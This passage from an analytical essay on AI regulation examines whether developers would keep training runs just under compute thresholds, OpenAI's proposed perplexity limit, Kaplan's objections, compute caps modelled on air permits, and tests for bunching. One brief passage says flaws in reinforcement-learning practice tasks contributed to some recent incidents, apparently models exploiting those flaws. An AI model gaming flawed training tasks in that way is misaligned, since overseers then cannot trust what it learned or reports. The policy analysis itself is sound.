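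These figures leave out competition. If customers move to whichever model is slightly better, six weeks of growth could be worth much more than $5 million, and the developer would have a stronger reason to cross the trigger. On the other hand, a developer that stays under it can use the spare chips for other work. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. At OpenAI's proportions, cutting every final run by 17.5% would free less than 2% of the research compute budget, which its researchers could easily use elsewhere.

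### Which developers would stop short

The same calculation gives the largest planned run that a developer would cut for a given saving in compliance costs.

| Compliance cost avoided | Largest run cut to just under 10^25 | Largest run cut to just under 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| $5 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| $20 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
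| $100 million | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

Even if compliance cost $100 million, nobody planning a training run of 10^27 operations would cut it to stay under the state threshold. The incentive to cut a run extends proportionally further above the EU threshold, because a run at that threshold costs only about $22 million and the same compliance cost is a larger share of the project. The EU duties also apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

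Under the state laws, a developer with $500 million or less in revenue would avoid little by staying under 10^26. The developer most likely to hold a run just below the trigger is a large company with a modest AI programme that is about to train its first model of that size. Its revenue from other business counts toward the $500 million, so it would become a "large" developer as soon as it crossed the trigger.

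The developers that might hold a run under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP are smaller. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year that Denain and Wu studied, which implies that it spent about $32 million on final runs. A single run at the threshold would have used most of that $32 million. A company of this size might well consider whether a slightly larger model justified the extra duties, though there is no evidence that MiniMax did.

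A developer whose runs grow fivefold a year would be tempted to stay under a threshold only briefly. If crossing cost $5 million, its planned runs would be in the range where staying under is worthwhile for about six weeks above 10^26 and about four months above 10^25. Since developers train large models only occasionally, most would skip that range. If a developer trains one new model a year, each five times the size of the last, the chance that one lands between 1 and 1.2 × 10^26 is about one in eight. Developers that stay near a threshold for years would be those whose customers don't need a bigger model.

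A law that delayed releases would have a much stronger effect. If a model would earn $1 billion a year and approval took three months, crossing the trigger could cost the developer $250 million in sales. By the same calculation, developers would shrink runs of up to 2.8 × 10^26 operations to stay under the trigger. Nvidia faced this kind of uncertainty about approval when it redesigned the RTX 4090.

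### A first filter that needs updating

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model, which poses less risk. On this view, a developer that stays under the threshold has done part of what the regulator wanted. The argument is good when staying under means giving up 17 months of growth, but weak when it means giving up only six weeks.

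*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer would make up for a 17.5% cut in compute in about two and a half months. Its model would be nearly as capable as the one it first planned, and the developer would have fewer duties.

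Both works answer that a threshold should only be a first filter that identifies models deserving a closer look. Tests of what those models can do then determine which precautions they need. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It also tracks cost, so the rules mostly spare small companies and universities.

Both also want regulators to update the figure. Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious in which direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. But regulators may also have reason to raise it, because cheaper chips bring smaller developers above the threshold and experience may show that models of that size do little harm. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures, such as capability tests or a model's number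 of users, if compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

Critics doubt that compute is a good enough guide even for a filter. Hooker questioned the link between compute and risk in a 2024 paper and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of these thresholds. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that the laws rest on the assumption that progress comes from larger main training runs, or "pretraining", while developers were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Developers and regulators may also disagree about which operations count towards the total, which matters most for models near the threshold.

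OpenAI's own figures show pretraining improving faster over the past year, so it has not hit the limits that Caputo thought it might be reaching. But the broader criticism gained support on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had been trained with less than 10^26 operations. Some had used much less, and they included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside the rules because of the 10^26 threshold.

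backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26. If so, the company has the duties of a large developer anyway, and it would have gained very little by keeping other models small.

Anthropic's models therefore look more like the result of efficient training than of bunching. A developer trying to avoid the threshold would stop close to it, but some of these models were well below it. Anthropic has also recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company shrinking its models to escape the rules would be unlikely to ask for that. But Anthropic has not published figures for each model, so one or two could be just under the threshold.

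The disclosure also suggests the $5 million estimate may be too high for some developers. The fivefold trend comes from the largest known runs, such as xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. If a company can build one of the best models with a fifth of that, stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 may cost it very little.

### A limit on perplexity

In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, instead of by how much computation training took. He suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in an essay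 on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September despite the competitive disadvantage.

Before each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

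The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI calculates loss with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a running variable. A developer with a more efficient training method can train a stronger model and stay under a compute threshold, but the stronger model would normally have a lower perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

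Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, as these OpenAI models show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
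| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Close to GPT-4o's | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable.

The second drawback is gaming. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that immediately, but might not notice a subtler version.

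This measure is easier to game than compute, because a developer can worsen its score without giving up any of the training run, much as Massachusetts contractors subtracted points from a spill's score. Cutting the run itself by 17.5% would involve a real loss. Developers would also calculate their own scores. OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code, so their figures are not comparable. The Rupture Brief reports that the essay by Altman and Brockman names no outside verifier.

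Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also points out that developers could use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

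Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller, because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

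Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, since others could amend it as problems appeared. They think outsiders could easily build a shared test for all the companies. They worry more that developers would accumulate better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit rose or someone broke it.

A perplexity limit is meant to stop models at that level until monitoring improves, so they would be expected to cluster there. Clustering would therefore not suggest that the limit had failed, though it might at a reporting threshold. A better test of the limit would be whether capability scores kept rising among models that had stopped at the same perplexity.

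### What a synthetic minor arrangement for training would need

The compute laws have no equivalent of the synthetic minor permit because their thresholds apply to the compute a developer has used or plans to use, and a developer can stay below them without anyone's permission. Air law classifies a plant by what it could emit, so an owner whose plant could exceed the threshold needs an enforceable limit to stay minor.

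An arrangement of this kind would make sense only if regulators counted potential training compute, which would put almost every serious developer above the threshold. About 6,400 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which at that rate could perform as many operations in about a day and a half. Since most research compute goes to other work, potential compute would exaggerate the size of a developer's models, just as assuming 8,760 hours of operation a year exaggerates the use of a backup generator.

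By analogy with air permits, the developer would first declare a cap, for example 9.5 × 10^25 operations for a named model. An air permit normally limits emissions over a rolling twelve months, but the effects of training on a model last longer than that. The compute cap would therefore have to cover all training over the model's lifetime.

The developer would then need a limit that an inspector could check. Chip-hours are easier to check than operations, just as a generator's running hours are easier to check than its tons of nitrogen oxides. But a limit on chip-hours would have to specify the number format used in training or assume the fastest one. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the gas permits that assumed combustors destroyed 95% of vapours. At the H100's top speed, 26 million chip-hours produce about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, which would be under the cap. Denain and Wu assume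 a speed about 50% higher for training that uses shorter, 8-bit numbers, and at that speed the same hours would produce 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which would exceed it.

Heim and Koessler note that companies that rent out chips could verify how much compute a customer used without revealing trade secrets. But several of the largest developers own their data centres, so an inspector or outside auditor would have to check compute use there.

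Records would be harder to design than the meter. If a tenth of a developer's research compute goes into final runs, its data centre's total is a poor measure of the compute used for any one model. The developer would have to log which jobs contributed to the capped model and update that model's total, perhaps monthly. An auditor could check the log against the chip-hours for the whole site. Regulators might also ask for more frequent checks above 80% of the trigger, as EPA does for synthetic minor sources near the threshold.

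To deter cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught would have to exceed what a developer could gain. If secretly exceeding the cap saved $5 million in compliance costs and regulators caught one case in five, a fine below $25 million would not be enough. Nobody can undo the training, but the regulator could treat the model as having been above the threshold since training began and impose every duty the developer had missed, as with a sham air permit.

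For most developers, such a cap would mainly restrict compute they never intended to put into a single model. It would affect training only where the developer would otherwise have exceeded it.

### What would reveal bunching

Suppose crossing a threshold cost $5 million and every developer responded to that cost. Based on the earlier estimate of 15 models a year in each tenfold range of compute, about one model a year would move to just below 10^26 and three or four to just below 10^25. The true numbers would be lower, because many of those models would come from companies that already had one above the threshold. The range within 5% below each threshold would normally hold one model every three years, so a researcher might find a cluster just below 10^25 within a few years but would need longer at 10^26.

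The researcher would need the developers' own compute records. If developers are holding runs under the trigger, there should be a surplus of runs between about 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations and a shortage just above, which should extend further if compliance is expensive. Developers might also choose 10^26 because it is a round number, so the surplus should be larger than at round numbers with no legal meaning, such as 10^24.

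The laws' exemptions provide comparison groups. If developers are avoiding the state duties, models just below 10^26 should come mainly from companies with more than $500 million in revenue and no earlier model above that threshold. Smaller companies have much less to avoid, so a similar cluster among them would suggest another cause, such as a chip shortage. At 10^25, researchers could compare developers that sell in the EU with those that do not.

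Planning documents, such as the advance compute estimates that EU rules require and companies' budgets and schedules for their chips, could be more revealing than the distribution itself. If a plan fell from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 after legal advice, with no change in the number of chips available, that would be strong evidence, even for a single model, that the developer held the run under the trigger. Finishing at 9.9 × 10^25 after using the full budget would not be strong evidence of this.

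A change in the threshold would be the best test, as it was for Pakistan's company taxes. If California adopted Anthropic's suggestion of 10^25 operations, developers would no longer have a reason to keep models just under 10^26, and any new cluster should appear just under 10^25. The EU threshold is already 10^25, so the clearest evidence would come from developers that sell in California but not in the EU.
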